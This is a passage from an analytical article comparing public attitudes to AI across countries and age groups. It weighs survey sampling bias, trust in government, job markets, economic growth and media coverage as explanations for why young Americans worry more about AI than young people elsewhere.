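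Both surveys reached people mostly online, which distorts results more in poorer countries. Nearly everyone in Norway or Singapore can fill in an online questionnaire. In Nigeria, people who join online panels are more likely to be young, live in a city and have a degree, and they may like AI more than other Nigerians do. In an invented example, 80% of a country's urban graduates like AI and 50% of everyone else does. If urban graduates are 30% of the population but 70% of the sample, the survey result will be 71%, while the true share is 59%.

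India shows how large the distortion may be. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of Indian employees regularly used AI at work. When Pew interviewed Indian adults in person a few months later, only 46% had heard or read anything about AI. Employees aren't typical of all adults, but they are unlikely to be that different. Stanford HAI points out that other data show more AI use in richer countries, the reverse of what the Melbourne survey found.

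Gillespie and colleagues found that the divide between emerging and advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education. The adjustment helps, but it only covers people who took part. Farmers with no internet connection are missing from the data, and young graduates who join survey panels may differ from those who don't.

Indonesians appear less optimistic about AI in Pew's in-person survey than in Ipsos's online one. Pew found that 32% of adults were more concerned than excited, 14% were more excited than concerned, and about half were equally concerned and excited. The surveys asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but some of the enthusiasm in the Ipsos results is probably due to who answered online.

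Online sampling can't explain all of the difference between countries. Singapore is rich and almost everyone there is online, yet people trust AI more than in most advanced economies. In South Korea, where Pew interviewed people by telephone, only 16% were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share of the 25 countries surveyed. Pew did not survey China, so the evidence for Chinese optimism comes from online samples, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

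People are not optimistic about AI in every emerging economy. The share of Brazilians who felt worried about AI rose from half in the Melbourne team's 2022 survey to 75% in 2024, while the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

Online samples may also understate differences by age. A 60-year-old Nigerian who answers surveys online is probably more comfortable with technology than most Nigerians that age, so older people would look more like the young than they are.

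### Younger Europeans and their jobs

In 2025, younger Europeans were also less worried than older ones about AI at work. The European Union's regular Eurobarometer survey found that more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively (European Commission, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that 71% of people aged 15 to 24 thought new technologies had a positive effect on their job, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Research by the European Central Bank also found that younger workers held more positive views. It reported that about 41% of all workers expected new technologies to improve their productivity or job opportunities, while only about 20% expected harm.

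In spring 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and Poland. In all eight, people over 30 were more likely than those under 30 to see generative AI as a threat to their job security, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. The difference was about 10 percentage points in Italy and Austria and smaller elsewhere.

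In Britain, class and use of generative AI mattered more than age. AI was seen as a threat by 58% of people who called themselves working class, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class, and by 48% of people who didn't use generative AI, compared with 21% of users. Young people use AI more, so part of the age difference may come from differences in AI use.

YouGov uses opt-in panels, where bogus respondents could make young Europeans look more positive about AI than they are. Pew's telephone survey gives some reason to trust YouGov's results, because it found a 15-point gap between younger and older Britons in the same direction.

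Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, reports that a 2026 European Commission survey of 18 member states found fear of losing work to AI highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated people. The Commission's April paper on AI and job security, *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), is probably based on the same survey. Stan concludes that the pattern is the same in Europe as in the United States.

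That goes too far, because Stan gives no percentages by age and the difference may be small. In EU consumer surveys in March 2026, 60% of Europeans were not afraid of losing their job to AI, and neither were 89% of people in Cyprus, according to Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board*. Young workers also have more working years to lose than people close to retirement, so they could fear more for their own jobs without thinking worse of AI in general.

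Still, this is the first sign that young Europeans might be following young Americans. The change since the Exeter study could be real, as AI improved a great deal in that year, but it could also come from the answers each survey offered. The Exeter study let people say that AI was both a threat and an opportunity, and about a third did. People who gave that answer would not count among those who saw only a threat, but they might well tell the Commission that they were afraid.

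European surveys disagree on other points too. The Commission found the most fear among less-educated people, while CESSDA, a consortium of social science data archives, describes a survey in which 47% of people with higher education felt their job was at risk because of AI. Estimates of how many workers use AI also differ. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports a European Central Bank estimate that 52% of workers in 11 euro-area countries use AI at work, about twice the Commission's figure of roughly 27% across its 18 countries. Since two official surveys differ this much on a simpler question, modest differences between age groups deserve little confidence.

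### Trust in government

People might worry less about AI if they expect their government to control it. In figures cited by Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, while 81% of Singaporeans did. The average was 54%. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to do this, a larger share than in Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina or Greece.

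Greece and Australia do not fit this explanation. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI, half the American share, but young Greeks were among the least worried people in the survey. In Australia, trust was high but young people were worried.

Across the 19 countries in the table, people aged 50 and over tend to worry less where trust is higher, with a correlation of −0.63. Among people under 35, the correlation is almost exactly zero. The trust figures cover all adults, and figures for the young alone might show a stronger link, but trust seems to explain differences between countries better for older people than for young people.

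People who are excited about AI are more likely to trust their governments to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Gillespie and colleagues also found that confidence in safeguards and institutions was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. But enthusiasm may cause the trust, rather than the reverse. Excited Brazilians were much more likely than concerned ones to trust the United States to regulate AI (58%, compared with 30%), and faith in American regulators seems unlikely to make a Brazilian excited about AI.

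### Jobs and economic growth

A poor job market for beginners could plausibly explain why young Americans are worried. Japan supports this explanation, because its ageing workforce leaves employers short of young recruits and its young people are hardly worried. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected the opposite.

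But youth unemployment has been far higher for years in Greece, Spain and South Africa than in the United States, and concern among young people there was 18%, 24% and 26%, respectively. In France, employers had cut permanent hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, yet only a quarter of young adults were mainly concerned.

Young people's views of AI may depend more on whether the job market is improving or worsening than on how good it is. Young Greeks grew up during a debt crisis and have seen jobs become easier to find, while American graduates expected a good market and found a worse one. Expecting job losses doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make young people mainly concerned about AI. Canadians were as pessimistic as Americans about jobs, but young Canadians were 11 points less likely than young Americans to be mainly concerned about AI.

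Past growth could have a similar effect. People in China or Indonesia have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, and may expect the same from AI. Young Europeans are also more hopeful about money than their elders. The Portugal News (2026) reported that in an EU survey of more than 26,000 people, 34% of those aged 55 and over expected their living standards to fall, compared with 17% of younger people. Among young adults in the United States, by contrast, slightly more now expect to be worse off than their parents than better off.

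Japan counts against this explanation. Its economy has grown slowly throughout its young adults' lives, but they were as unworried about AI as young Israelis. The French were the most pessimistic in the EU survey, with 44% expecting their situation to get worse, but young French adults were as concerned about AI as those in the median country. The American economy has grown faster than those of Germany, Italy and Japan over the past 15 years, but this hasn't made young Americans more hopeful about AI.

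### How the media report on AI

Young people's views may also differ between countries because they hear different things about AI. The four mainly English-speaking countries in the table are all among the six with the most worried young adults. People in Australia, Canada and Britain can follow American AI executives' warnings about lost jobs without translation. Australians trust their government to regulate AI far more than Americans do, so a shared distrust of government does not explain why young adults in both countries are worried.

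English-speaking countries have much else in common, though, including similar economies with many office jobs. Most young people in the Netherlands and Sweden read English well and use American social media, but their levels of concern, 26% and 24%, were close to those in France and Spain. Young Italians and Brazilians, who get most of their news in languages other than English, were at least as worried as young Britons.

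The amount of AI coverage is a poor explanation for these differences. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The tone of the coverage could still matter, but Pew didn't ask whether the news people had heard was good or bad.
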